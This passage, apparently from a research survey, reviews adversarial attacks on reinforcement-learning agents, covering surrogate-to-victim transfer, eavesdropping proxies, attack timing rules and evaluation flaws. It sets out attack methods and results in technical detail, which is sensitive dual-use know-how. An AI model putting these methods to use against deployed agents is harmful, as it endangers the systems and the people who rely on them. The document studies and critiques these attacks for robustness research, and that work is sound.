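Korkmaz also tested perturbations on different victim networks. In Pong, perturbations from one double DQN had an impact of 1.0 on four variants of the algorithm, and at least 0.966 when they came from another game. The variants were fairly similar. Two differed only in how they sampled past experience, and the architectural change was a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.

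A further test attacked agents trained to resist perturbations. Inputs made for an ordinary agent in the same game had an impact of 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, compared with at most 0.061 for noise. Korkmaz infers that the two kinds of agent share "the exact same" sensitive directions. That inference is too strong, because one direction can harm both agents without being the most sensitive direction of either. It is also in tension with an earlier finding of Korkmaz's. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that the smallest effective perturbations for agents trained to resist them have lower spatial frequencies, and so smoother patterns, than those for ordinary agents.

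The argument that these directions correspond to features is based on how the agent's actions change. In JamesBond, 34.5% of changed actions became the same action, which kept the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. One fixed perturbation did more damage than a new one for every frame (0.612 compared with 0.098), because the new ones pushed the agent towards a different action each time. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changes went to one action. In RoadRunner, 27.9% went to the two actions that move the player directly left, about two and a half times what an even spread over all 18 actions would give. Korkmaz reads such shifts as signs of a fragile feature that the agent uses to decide where to go.

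A simpler explanation is that if a network is close to linear, a fixed perturbation adds roughly the same amount to a given action's value in every frame, so it will keep favouring the same action whether or not it matches any feature of the game. Korkmaz's proof for the linear case relies on this effect, since moving the input along one action's weights makes the agent choose that action in every state. The action counts also can't refute the shared-feature explanation, because Korkmaz allows that one feature may favour different actions in different states.

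The shared-feature explanation would be less plausible if perturbations from an untrained network, or from one trained on scrambled rewards, transferred just as well. The cause would then be the architecture or the way the frames are processed, rather than anything that predicts reward. The explanation would also be less plausible if a smooth or sparse pattern of the same norm, made without using any network's gradients, did similar damage. Such a pattern would be a better control than random noise, which has no spatial structure.

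Korkmaz's experiments show that different agents are sensitive to the same directions, but the claim also requires those directions to be useful, and evidence for that is missing. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the fragile features carried information about ordinary images. The equivalent for agents would be to show that an agent can earn reward from the fragile patterns alone.

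### Transfer between world-model agents

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied which part of the surrogate the attacker disrupts. They tested four agents of the Dreamer family. Unlike DQNs, these agents learn a model of how their environment changes, carry a memory from frame to frame, and choose continuous movements instead of picking from a list of Q-values. All four have the same basic structure and training budget and differ mainly in how they learn to represent their observations.

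The transfer test used one task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a point. Zhang, Tan and colleagues used a repeated form of FGSM to craft perturbations on one agent, then tested them on the other three at six values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.16. They averaged the victim's score over that range, divided it by 1,000 and subtracted the result from 1 to get the transfer drop.

Perturbations from the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent produced an average drop of 0.76 to 0.77 in each of the three victims, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for those from the original Dreamer. The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the choice of victim. Two of the victims were the same in both comparisons, so differences between victims can't account for the result.

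The drop somewhat overstates the damage, because an agent that scores 930 without any attack already has a drop of 0.07. Random perturbations can also lower scores. In the wider benchmark of ten such tasks, they alone corresponded to drops of 0.18 to 0.40, but the transfer test includes no random-perturbation baseline for the reaching task.

Attacks that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward, or made its choice of action more random, transferred best, while attacks on the consistency of its internal predictions transferred worst. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the first two exploit weaknesses less tied to a single model. That would fit the idea that agents share what the task demands, since each must judge how well the arm is doing but can organize its memory in its own way. But the same two attacks were also the strongest with full access to the victim, coming first in 60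 of 80 combinations of agent and task, while the attack on internal predictions came first in only four. They may transfer best simply because they do more damage.

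## How much the surrogate must share with the victim

If agents have the same weaknesses because they have learned the same task, even a crude copy of the victim should be enough to attack it. The copy may be crude because the attacker has few recordings of the victim's play, cannot use the victim's environment, or does not know its learning algorithm or layers. Researchers have tested attackers with each of these limits, though rarely one at a time.

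### Few recordings of the victim

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) built surrogates from recordings of victims playing CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps per episode. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed as four numbers, rather than as an image. The victims were a DQN, an agent trained with A2C, and an agent trained with PPO2, a version of PPO.

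The attacker watched each victim for 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps and recorded its states, actions and rewards. If the victim balances the pole for the full 500 steps every time, 1,000 steps are only two episodes. An ordinary DQN would learn poorly from so little data, because the recordings contain few examples of actions the victim avoids. The network could greatly overestimate the value of such an action, and the error would go uncorrected.

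Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), a method for learning from an expert before practising, deals with this by adding a term to the loss:

$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a) \right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's action, and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for any other, which Behzadan and Hsu set to 0.8. Suppose the expert pushes left, and the surrogate values left at 1.0 and right at 0.5. The larger of 1.0 and 0.5 + 0.8 is 1.3, so the term equals 0.3 and training pushes the two values further apart. It reaches zero once left leads by 0.8. The full loss is

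$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}$$

where $J_{DQ}$ is the usual double DQN error, $J_n$ is a similar error computed over ten steps instead of one, $J_{L2}$ penalizes large weights, and the $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms.

The surrogate first trains on the recordings alone, for 5,000 updates. It then plays the game itself, so the attacker still needs a copy of the environment. From then on, the surrogate learns from both the recordings and its own play. When its memory fills up, it overwrites its own old transitions but never the recordings. Behzadan and Hsu stopped training after 100,000 steps, too early for the surrogate to have learned to play optimally.

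To test transfer, they used FGSM on the surrogate to alter each state, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01. Whenever this changed the surrogate's action, they fed the altered state to the victim and counted a success if the victim's action changed too. The table gives the number of successes per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Victim | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 1,000 recorded steps |
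|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 | 78.19 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 156.44 | 151.47 | 21.58 |
| PPO2 | 173.94 | 112.96 | 74.71 |

The attacker changed the DQN's action in 35% of all states after recording 5,000 steps, but in less than 1% after recording 1,000. CartPole has only two actions, so any change makes the DQN take the other one, and the ambiguity in Behzadan and Munir's 70% figure does not arise here.

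But these counts can't be converted to transfer rates, because Behzadan and Hsu do not report how many altered states fooled the surrogate. If FGSM fooled the poorest DQN surrogate in 10 states per episode, 3.30 successes would be a transfer rate of 33%, which would mean that the surrogate was hard to fool but its adversarial inputs transferred fairly well. If FGSM fooled it in 300 states, the rate would be about 1%, which would mean that the inputs hardly transferred at all.

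The experiment also lacks a comparison with random noise, which matters more in CartPole than in most tasks. An agent that balances well keeps the pole nearly upright, where pushing left and pushing right are often about equally good. A random change of 0.01 in the pole's angle, which is more than half a degree, might therefore often change the action too. The steep decline in the table could appear even if the altered states worked no better than noise, if the surrogates with fewer recordings were fooled less often and so supplied fewer of those states.

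Behzadan and Hsu attribute the decline to the surrogate's training data, which resemble the victim's more closely as the recordings grow. That is plausible, but a surrogate with more recordings has probably also learned to play better, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The results are also uneven, which is another reason for caution. Halving the recordings from 5,000 steps reduced the attacker's successes against the DQN by more than half but barely reduced them against the A2C agent. If each entry comes from a single trained surrogate, chance differences between training runs could account for some of this unevenness. Testing a surrogate that practised for the same 100,000 steps without any recordings would have shown how much the recordings add.

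### No access to the environment

An attacker who cannot practise in the victim's environment can learn only by eavesdropping. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the agent chooses an action and returns it over a separate channel. An attacker who can intercept and alter the images may be unable to read the actions or the rewards, perhaps because they are encrypted. Inkawhich, Chen and Li define four threat models according to what the attacker can read, and propose a surrogate, which they call a proxy, for each.

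| Threat model | What the attacker reads | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | "psychic": predicts the next frame |
| SR | states and rewards | "assessor": predicts the discounted reward still to come |
| SA | states and actions | "imitator": predicts the victim's action |
| SRA | states, rewards and actions | any of the three, with help in timing the attack |

The imitator is an ordinary classifier trained with the victim's actions as labels. It resembles Papernot and colleagues' surrogate for image classifiers, except that the attacker cannot choose which inputs the victim labels. To train the assessor, the attacker waits until an episode ends and then calculates the discounted sum of rewards that followed each frame. The psychic is trained without actions or rewards, but the frames contain some information about the victim's choices. For example, if the paddle in Breakout is further left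 in the next frame, the victim has moved left.

FGSM needs a loss, and there is no obvious one for a network that predicts a value or an image. Taking the proxy's own output as the correct answer gives a loss of zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues add a small constant $c$ to it. For an assessor with estimate $V$, a squared-error loss would be

$$J(x) = \left(V(x) - V(s) - c\right)^2$$

and its gradient at the unaltered frame $s$ is $-2c\,\nabla V(s)$. If $c$ is positive, the FGSM step is therefore $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla V(s))$, which makes the frame look less valuable to the assessor. (The assessor actually trains with the Huber loss, which behaves like squared error when errors are small, so the direction is the same.) For the psychic, adding the same constant to every predicted pixel would produce a step that darkens the predicted frame as a whole. Neither attack refers to the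 victim's actions, so it is far from obvious that either should change them.

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Inkawhich and colleagues first found that adding small random noise to the frames was enough to lower the scores of ordinary agents considerably. They therefore attacked only agents trained with such noise, so that a drop in score would be evidence of transfer and not just of sensitivity to any disturbance. This precaution makes their results more convincing than the CartPole counts.

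They altered every frame, tried five values of $\varepsilon$ in each game, and averaged each score over ten episodes. For comparison, they also attacked the victims with a conventional surrogate, which had the same design as the victim and had trained in the environment. They present the resulting scores as curves, without exact figures. Against the DQNs:

- Imitators did about as much damage as the conventional surrogate in all four games.
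- Assessors generally needed a larger $\varepsilon$ to do the same damage.
- Psychics were generally weaker than imitators, but roughly matched both the imitator and the conventional surrogate in Breakout.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that psychics did well in Breakout because its next frame is exactly predictable, whereas the other games contain things outside the victim's control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. But a paddle that follows fixed rules is predictable too. It may matter more that the victim's own paddle is one of the few moving things in Breakout, so a psychic has to attend to it to predict the next frame. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the psychic attended to everything that moved, and the assessor attended less to the submarine than to the objects around it. Of the three surrogates, the imitator had the attention closest to the victim's.

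The psychic is also hard to fit into the explanation that inputs transfer because two networks have similar decision boundaries. It chooses no actions and therefore has no boundary between them. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a proxy needs only input gradients of a similar shape to the victim's, and express this as an ideal the attacker would like to reach:

$$\min_M \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \nabla_x J_M(x_i) - c\, \nabla_x J_T(x_i) \right\rVert$$

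Here $J_M$ is the proxy's loss, $J_T$ is the victim's loss, and $c$ is an unknown scaling constant, different from the constant in the assessor's loss. The attacker cannot compute this without the victim's gradients, so it describes a good proxy but does not provide a way to train one. It agrees with the linear example, in which an input transfers when enough of the surrogate's signs match the victim's, whatever the surrogate's output means.

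FGSM failed to transfer in Pong in tests by Yu and Sun and by He and colleagues, who used surrogates whose layers differed from the victim's. Different layers alone do not prevent FGSM from transferring in that game, however. Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately gave their imitator the smaller network that Mnih and colleagues had used in 2013, and it still did about as much damage as a surrogate with the victim's own layers. The imitator may have succeeded because it had learned the victim's own choices, or because the perturbations were larger. The perturbation that Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate for Pong has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, ten times the largest in Yu and Sun's Pong tests.

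They also tried a version of FGSM that takes several steps and accumulates the gradients, but to their surprise, it did no better than a single step. Like He and colleagues, they suspect overfitting, although Yu and Sun mostly found the opposite. The proxies' unusual losses can't fully explain the disagreement, because the extra steps didn't help with the conventional surrogate either.

An eavesdropper who reads both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, a version of the psychic predicts the next frame and the assessor estimates its value. If the values differ widely, the choice of action matters, so the attacker alters the frame. This worked markedly better than altering frames at random times, but worse than using a conventional surrogate to choose the times. A proxy is trained only on the consequences of one victim's actions, whereas a conventional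 surrogate has also tried the alternatives during its own training.

Like the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study, the imitator rarely saw what the victim does after a mistake. It still did about as well as a surrogate that had made many mistakes of its own during training. An attacker that alters every frame may not need to know much about how the victim recovers from mistakes.

The eavesdropper needs less access but more data. Each proxy trained on sets of 100,000 labelled states, going through every set 30 times in batches of 64, and received 2.5 million updates in total. If an update means one batch, the attacker used about 53 sets, or 5.3 million frames of the victim's play. At the 8 frames per second of Behzadan and Munir's Pong game, collecting them would take more than a week of continuous eavesdropping. Behzadan and Hsu's attacker recorded about a thousandth as many states, though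 its task was much simpler and it had access to the environment. Nobody has tested how quickly the imitator's advantage would disappear with fewer frames.

### A different learning algorithm

The clearest evidence that an attack can work when the surrogate and victim use different algorithms comes from simulated robots. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* defines an adversarial input as a physical state from which the robot goes on to fall, such as one with a slightly different joint position, rather than as an altered observation. The researchers searched for such states with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next state to try. For the hopping robot, the search could shift each coordinate by at most 0.001. They then started other agents from the same states and recorded how many also failed.

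| States the hopper starts from | A2C agent fails | PPO agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| found on the A2C agent | 100% | 13% |
| found on the PPO agent | 98% | 23% for states found on TRPO; 100% for its own |
| random, within the same limit | 1.29% | 0.41% |

States found on a third agent, trained with TRPO, made the A2C agent fail 97% of the time but the PPO agent only 23% of the time. The A2C agent was therefore easier to attack than the PPO agent, whichever surrogate was used.

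The attacker lost most of its successes with the wrong surrogate, but even the weakest transfer, 13%, was about thirty times the rate at which random states made the PPO agent fail.

Transfer can be this one-sided if most of one agent's failures are also failures for the other. If both sets of states were fair samples of each agent's failures, the states that defeat both agents would make up 98% of the PPO agent's failures and 13% of the A2C agent's. The A2C agent would then have about 7.5 times as many failures as the PPO agent, but random states made it fail only about three times as often. The A2C agent's larger set of weaknesses therefore explains why attacks transfer better to it than from it, and perhaps part of the size of the difference. The calculation is rough because the search for each agent's failures started from that agent's own movements.

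An agent that fails more often than others can still be a good surrogate. Random states made the TRPO agent fail 1.71% of the time, more often than the PPO or A2C agent, yet the states found on it transferred to the A2C agent almost perfectly. The PPO agent was not hard to attack directly either, since the search made it fail more often than the other two.

Transfer depended on the robot as well as the algorithm. States transferred less between agents controlling a running robot, HalfCheetah, than between those controlling the hopper or a four-legged robot called Ant. For Ant, states found on one agent made every other agent fail more than 78% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about DQNs, since none of the agents was a DQN and the attacker moved the robot itself instead of altering what the agent saw. Failure may also be unavoidable in some states, for example if the robot's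 momentum will make it fall whatever it does, and such states would transfer between any two agents.

He and colleagues report that the choice of surrogate mattered much less in their experiments, where repeating their own attack, AAT, with different surrogates made little difference to the damage. The victim's algorithm also made little difference in their Breakout results. Transferred FGSM left the DQN with 33% of its normal score and the A3C, TRPO and PPO victims with 31% each. Transferred AAT left all four with between 5% and 8%.

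This even pattern does not hold for every method. Under TSGE, an attack that uses a policy trained to deceive the victim, the PPO victim kept 21% of its score and the DQN 12%. Under PIA, which trains the attacker in a game against the victim, the PPO victim kept 24% and the DQN 15%. He and colleagues attribute TSGE's weaker results on continuous control tasks to structural differences between the deceptive policy and the victim's policy. This suggests that attacks relying on a learned policy may be more sensitive to such differences.

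The quality of the recorded attacks AAT learns from seems to matter more than the surrogate. In Seaquest, the DQN normally scored 2385. AAT reduced that to 360 after learning from attacks that had removed more than 80% of the score, to 367 after learning from attacks that had removed 50% to 80%, and only to 2326 after learning from random attacks. A better surrogate can hardly make up for recordings that contain no effective perturbations.

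### Different layers

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) comes closest to testing the effects of network size and algorithm separately. It transferred perturbations between four intrusion detectors: a DQN with four hidden layers of 64 units, a DQN with six layers of 128, and PPO and A2C agents with four layers of 64. Transfer between the two DQNs changes only the network size, while transfer from the smaller DQN to the PPO agent changes the algorithm but keeps the hidden layers the same size.

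The attacker needed only about 600 traffic samples to compute each perturbation. The researchers judged the transferred attacks "decent" across the pairs. They used the comparison to argue that the attack transfers in general, but did not conclude whether layers or algorithms matter more.

Transfer is easier in this task than it would be in a game. All four agents learned from the same dataset, and the task is really classification, so acting differently did not give them different experience. Each input has 76 features, but the attacker may directly change only a handful, such as the number of packets, and must then recalculate the features that depend on them, such as packets per second. Perturbations made on different agents therefore have to use the same few features, which limits how much they can differ.

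A perturbation could also work on all four agents simply because it makes malicious traffic look more like benign traffic. Shifting malicious traffic in the direction from the average malicious sample to the average benign one, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, would show how much a surrogate contributes.

### Which shared factor matters most

An attacker can train a surrogate with access to either the environment or the victim's play. Huang and colleagues' surrogates learned from the environment, without the victim's play.

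| Surrogate | Practises in the environment | Learns from the victim's play | Learning method | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir's second DQN | no | yes | same | similar |
| Huang and colleagues, across algorithms | yes | no | different | same |
| Behzadan and Hsu, DQN victim | yes | yes | related | not reported |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, imitator | no | yes | different | different |

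The surrogate probably most needs to have learned to respond to the parts of the observation that decide the victim's action. The best evidence is the comparison between the imitator and the assessor, which both learned from the victim's play and had the same layers except for the output. The main difference was that the imitator learned to predict actions and the assessor learned to predict future reward, and perturbations crafted on the imitator transferred better. Part of the gap could come from the different losses used to craft the perturbations, or from future reward being harder to predict accurately.

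Sharing the game helps because it leads agents to attend to the same things, but it may not be necessary. Perturbations that Korkmaz made in one game sometimes ruined agents' play in another, though those agents had closely related designs.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of layers in a game-playing DQN. The imitator's success shows that an attack can work despite a difference in layers, but not how much the difference weakens it, because the imitator also benefited from learning the victim's choices. To measure the effect, a researcher could train two imitators on the same recordings, one with the victim's layers and one with different layers, check that they predict the victim's actions equally well, and compare their attacks at the same $\varepsilon$.

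The input format has received even less attention. An attacker who intercepts the finished frames knows their size and how many the victim stacks, but one who alters the image before preprocessing may have to guess both. FGSM often raises one pixel and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, and if the victim's preprocessing averages the two, the changes cancel. A surrogate that matches the victim in every other respect could therefore still produce perturbations that don't reach the victim's network.

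## Whether changed actions become lost reward

A perturbation that changes the victim's action may not reduce its reward. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from one game of Pong. At step 84, when the ball was about to arrive, an altered frame changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent missed the ball. At step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, an altered frame did not affect the reward. A transfer rate would count a changed action at either step as a success.

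Some changes of action do not alter the paddle's movement. Atari Pong has six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three effects: up, down and nothing. If two actions produce each effect, one in five of the possible swaps leaves the paddle's movement unchanged.

### What a changed action costs

For a victim with fixed weights, the cost of an attack has an exact form. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the return to expect if the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays on without interference. Let $\pi(s_t)$ be the action it would choose from the clean frame at step $t$, and $\tilde a_t$ the action it takes under attack. Without discounting, the expected loss is

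$$R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left( Q^\pi(s_t, \pi(s_t)) - Q^\pi(s_t, \tilde a_t) \right)\right]$$

where the states $s_t$ are those the victim passes through while under attack. A step at which the action stays the same adds nothing to the sum, and a harmless change adds almost nothing. The loss may come from two or three steps out of hundreds. Earlier attacks also affect the sum by determining which states come later.

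A term can also be negative, since a trained agent is imperfect and a forced change may happen to improve on its choice. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Minimalistic Attacks* that any changed action leads to a suboptimal return, but that is true only if the original action was the single best one.

An attacker can therefore change actions, force chosen actions or lower the return without achieving the others. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) reports that one attack on a Pong agent altered 56% of the frames, changed the action every time, and left the agent with −9.38 points. Another attack altered only 4% of the frames and changed the action 98% of the time, yet left the agent with a lower score of −11.44.

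Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in their black-box attacks, where adversarial inputs made agents take unwanted actions more often than random noise did but often lowered the score only marginally more. FGSM's clear advantage over noise in Kos and Song's white-box tests came at small perturbation sizes. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, but noise of 0.05 severely reduced its score. The advantage therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, and an attack may look powerful at a size where random noise alone would do much of the damage.

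Forcing a DQN to take a chosen action reduces its reward only if the attacker chooses a harmful action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks with different aims on the same DQNs, giving each attack full access to the network and the same $\varepsilon$. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes.

| Game and ε | No attack | Random noise | Away from the preferred action | Towards the lowest-valued action | PA-AD |
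|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Seaquest, 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 2,304 |

In six of the seven games tested, steering the victim towards the action it valued least did less damage than steering it away from the action it valued most, although the first attack sounds more harmful. One possible reason is that a perturbation this small often fails to force a particular action. The returns alone cannot show whether that happened or whether the forced actions reduced the reward less than expected.

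PA-AD did the most damage in all seven. It trains a "director" to choose the victim's next action, and an "actor" crafts the perturbation to cause it. Since the director learns from the reward the victim loses over time, it can choose an action that looks harmless now but leads to lost reward later. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found that a targeted attack guided by a separate deceptive policy beat untargeted attacks in Space Invaders and BeamRider.

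Delayed effects make damage harder to measure. Wu and colleagues note that an attack's effect may not appear for several steps, and for this reason He and colleagues link each perturbation to earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues built a "time-bomb" attack, which alters the current input to change an action after a set delay, so a test that checks only the next action would miss it.

Sometimes the return is the wrong measure. In *RAT* (2024), an attack that makes robots carry out behaviour the attacker chooses, success means that an object ends up close enough to a chosen position. Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" also tries to bring a game to a chosen state. It samples 2,000 sequences of future actions, uses a video-prediction model to find those that end nearest the goal, and refines the plan. It then crafts a perturbation to force the first action, and plans again from the next frame.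 In three of five Atari games, it reached states up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. But Lin and colleagues generated the goals by taking random actions, so reaching one did not necessarily reduce the agent's reward.

### Choosing when to attack

If only a few actions matter, an attacker can leave most frames alone. Lin and colleagues proposed attacking only when the victim strongly prefers one action over another. For a DQN, they measure this preference as

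$$c(s) = \max_a \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}} - \min_a \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1. The attacker alters the frame when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, and tries to force the action that the victim likes least.

Suppose the Q-values for UP, DOWN and STAY are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The softmax gives UP a probability of 0.41 and DOWN 0.28, so $c$ is 0.14. If the Q-values are 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1 instead, $c$ is 0.53. With $\beta = 0.3$, the attacker would act only in the second state. The value of $c$ depends on the scale of the Q-values, so a threshold that suits one game may be useless in another.

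In five Atari games, this rule altered 25% of frames on average and did as much damage as attacking every frame. The perturbations came from a version of the C&W attack that limited the change to each pixel to 0.007, and the attacker had full access to the DQN and A3C victims.

Kos and Song's rule, also from 2017, uses the victim's estimate of future reward. They attacked an A3C agent in Pong using FGSM with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, but only when this estimate exceeded 1.4. The attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than attacking every tenth frame, which altered about 125. They also tried calculating a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as calculating one for every frame and took less computation.

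The next action may matter little even when expected reward is high, because the agent may be about to score whatever it does. Conversely, one correct move may save an agent in a poor position. Lin and colleagues' rule addresses this by comparing actions, but it relies on the victim's estimate of how much they differ.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Lin and colleagues' rule can choose poor moments to attack in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The rule tended to attack on straights, where the agent had strong preferences because it could earn more reward, but the car was easier to crash near a corner. Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead predicted the state a few steps ahead for each possible sequence of forced actions. They attacked only if one of those sequences would take the agent far enough from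 its normal course.

Their method needed one altered step to crash the car, compared with about 80 for Lin and colleagues' rule. In Pong and Breakout it needed two, compared with six and five. These low counts depend on knowing in advance what makes a state dangerous, such as the car's distance from the centre of the road. A variant without this knowledge used the victim's lost reward to learn when to attack, and needed three steps in each Atari game. Later attacks also look several steps ahead. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, starts an attack where it predicts the largest total fall in Q-values.

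All these timed attacks on Atari agents used the victim's network to craft their perturbations, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues relied on C&W to force the chosen action every time. An attacker with only a surrogate is less able to rely on each perturbation working. If each had an independent 70% chance of success, both perturbations in a two-step attack would work only 49% of the time.

### A timed attack planned on a surrogate

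Behzadan and Hsu planned a timed attack on CartPole using surrogates trained on recordings of the victims. At each step, their attacker either left the observation alone or made the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value according to the surrogate. The attacker, itself a DQN, was penalized 1 point for each perturbation and rewarded at the end of the episode by the victim's shortfall from 500 points, the highest possible score.

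The table gives the average regret, which is the return lost to the attack, with the average number of perturbations in brackets. The comparison using the victim's own values comes from *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019).

| Victim | Victim's own values | Surrogate, 5,000 recorded steps | Surrogate, 1,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
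| DQN | 491.15 (6.95) | 490.73 (7.12) | 486.37 (10.55) |
| A2C | 488.16 (8.71) | 490.88 (8.48) | 487.21 (6.23) |
| PPO2 | 490.47 (7.72) | 490.23 (8.73) | 477.61 (7.31) |

Against the DQN, planning with the better surrogate was almost as effective as planning with the victim's own Q-values. A regret of 490.73 means the pole fell after about nine steps, so the attacker was hardly selective, altering roughly seven of the nine observations the victim received. Most perturbations also came at the start of an episode when the attacker had full access. CartPole favours an early attack because every extra step earns the victim a point, and the attacker does not have to wait for a ball to arrive.

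Behzadan and Hsu assume that every perturbation succeeds, which is the most important qualification to their result. Their experiment therefore shows that a surrogate can identify harmful actions, but not that inputs crafted on the surrogate can force the victim to take them.

This assumption matters because the attacker probably could not have carried out the planned attack at the $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 used in their separate transfer test. In that test, with 1,000 recorded steps, FGSM on the surrogate changed the DQN's action only 3.30 times per 500-step episode. The planned attack, using the same amount of data, requires 10.55 forced actions in about 14 steps.

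If each attempt instead had an independent 70% chance of success, similar to the transfer rate Behzadan and Munir reported between two DQNs, seven successes would take an average of $7/0.7 = 10$ attempts. Seven attempts in a row would all succeed only about 8% of the time ($0.7^7$). Ten attempts is a reasonable estimate if a failed attempt only wastes a step. In CartPole, however, a failed attempt also lets the victim push the pole back towards the vertical, which may undo some of the earlier damage.

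The companion study gives some idea of how fewer successes affect an attack. With a limit of five perturbations, the regret was 462.5 for the DQN but only 224 for A2C and 268.2 for PPO2. Against those two agents, losing a few perturbations reduced the damage by about half. However, the attackers in that test had trained with the limit and did not have to cope with unexpected failures.

Real failures would probably come in runs rather than independently. In an extreme case, every perturbation might work in 70% of episodes and none in the other 30%. The transfer rate would still be 70%, but a run of seven successes would occur in 70% of episodes, compared with 8% if failures were independent. Even an attacker who knows exactly which actions to force therefore can't predict the return from the average transfer rate alone.

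### Whether learned timing carries over

Li and colleagues trained a DQN to decide at each frame whether to attack, then tested whether its timing still worked with a different crafting method or in a different game. They had full access to the victim throughout. Their experiments tested whether a timing policy transfers, not whether a perturbation crafted on a surrogate works on the victim.

Their attacker's reward, which also serves as the evaluation score, is

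$$r = 0.5\,(r_s - r_a) + 0.5\,\frac{R_u - R}{R_u - R_l}$$

Here $r_s$ is the share of attacks that change the action, $r_a$ is the share of frames attacked, $R$ is the victim's return, and $R_u$ and $R_l$ are the highest and lowest returns. An attacker scores higher by succeeding often, attacking few frames and lowering the victim's return.

In Seaquest, the only game in which different crafting methods were swapped, the timing carried over fairly well. A policy trained with PGD scored 0.81 with either PGD or FGSM and 0.72 with C&W, which was better than the 0.69 of a policy trained with C&W itself.

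Timing transferred much less well between games. The Pong policy scored 0.98 in Pong but between 0.47 and 0.64 in the other four games. The Seaquest policy scored 0.81 in Seaquest but 0.04 in Pong and 0.10 in Boxing. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to retrain or adjust the policy for a new game, though they take the scores of around 0.5 as a sign of some transferability.

Those middling scores are weak evidence of harm. An attacker that altered a handful of frames and changed the action each time would score almost 0.5 even if the victim lost no reward, because $r_s - r_a$ would be close to 1. The score would also be 0.5 if the attacker altered every frame, always changed the action and drove the return to its minimum. The published scores for transfers between games do not distinguish these cases.

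### What an adequate test reports

A test of a transferred attack should report the transfer rate and the victim's return with and without the attack, since most attackers want to lower the return. If many actions change but the return barely falls, the attacker is choosing the wrong moments or the wrong actions. If few actions change, the problem is in the surrogate or the crafting method. For a targeted attack, the test should count the times the victim took the attacker's chosen action separately from the times its action merely changed. A test of a timed attack should also report failed attempts, which take up the attacker's time and may expose the attack.

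Researchers should report $\varepsilon$ and how they measure the perturbation's size, and compare the attack with random noise of the same size. For a timed attack, they should add the noise to the same frames. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of crafting the perturbation from the effect of choosing when to apply it.

Finally, the test needs several independently trained victims. Running one agent for a thousand episodes measures its return precisely, but the surrogate may share that agent's weaknesses by chance. Results should therefore include the spread between victims as well as between episodes.

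## Whether victims can be trained to resist

When Behzadan and Munir proposed their attack, they doubted that existing defences would stop it. The two main ones, defensive distillation and retraining on adversarial inputs (adversarial training), came from work on image classifiers. Other researchers had already broken distillation. Behzadan and Munir argued that adversarial training only forces the attacker to use larger perturbations, that nobody can compute every adversarial input to train on, and that the retrained network will have new adversarial inputs. All of this came from research on classifiers, and they tested neither defence on a DQN. Forcing the attacker to use larger perturbations also helps the defender, because transferred inputs often need large ones already and a large enough change is easy to notice.

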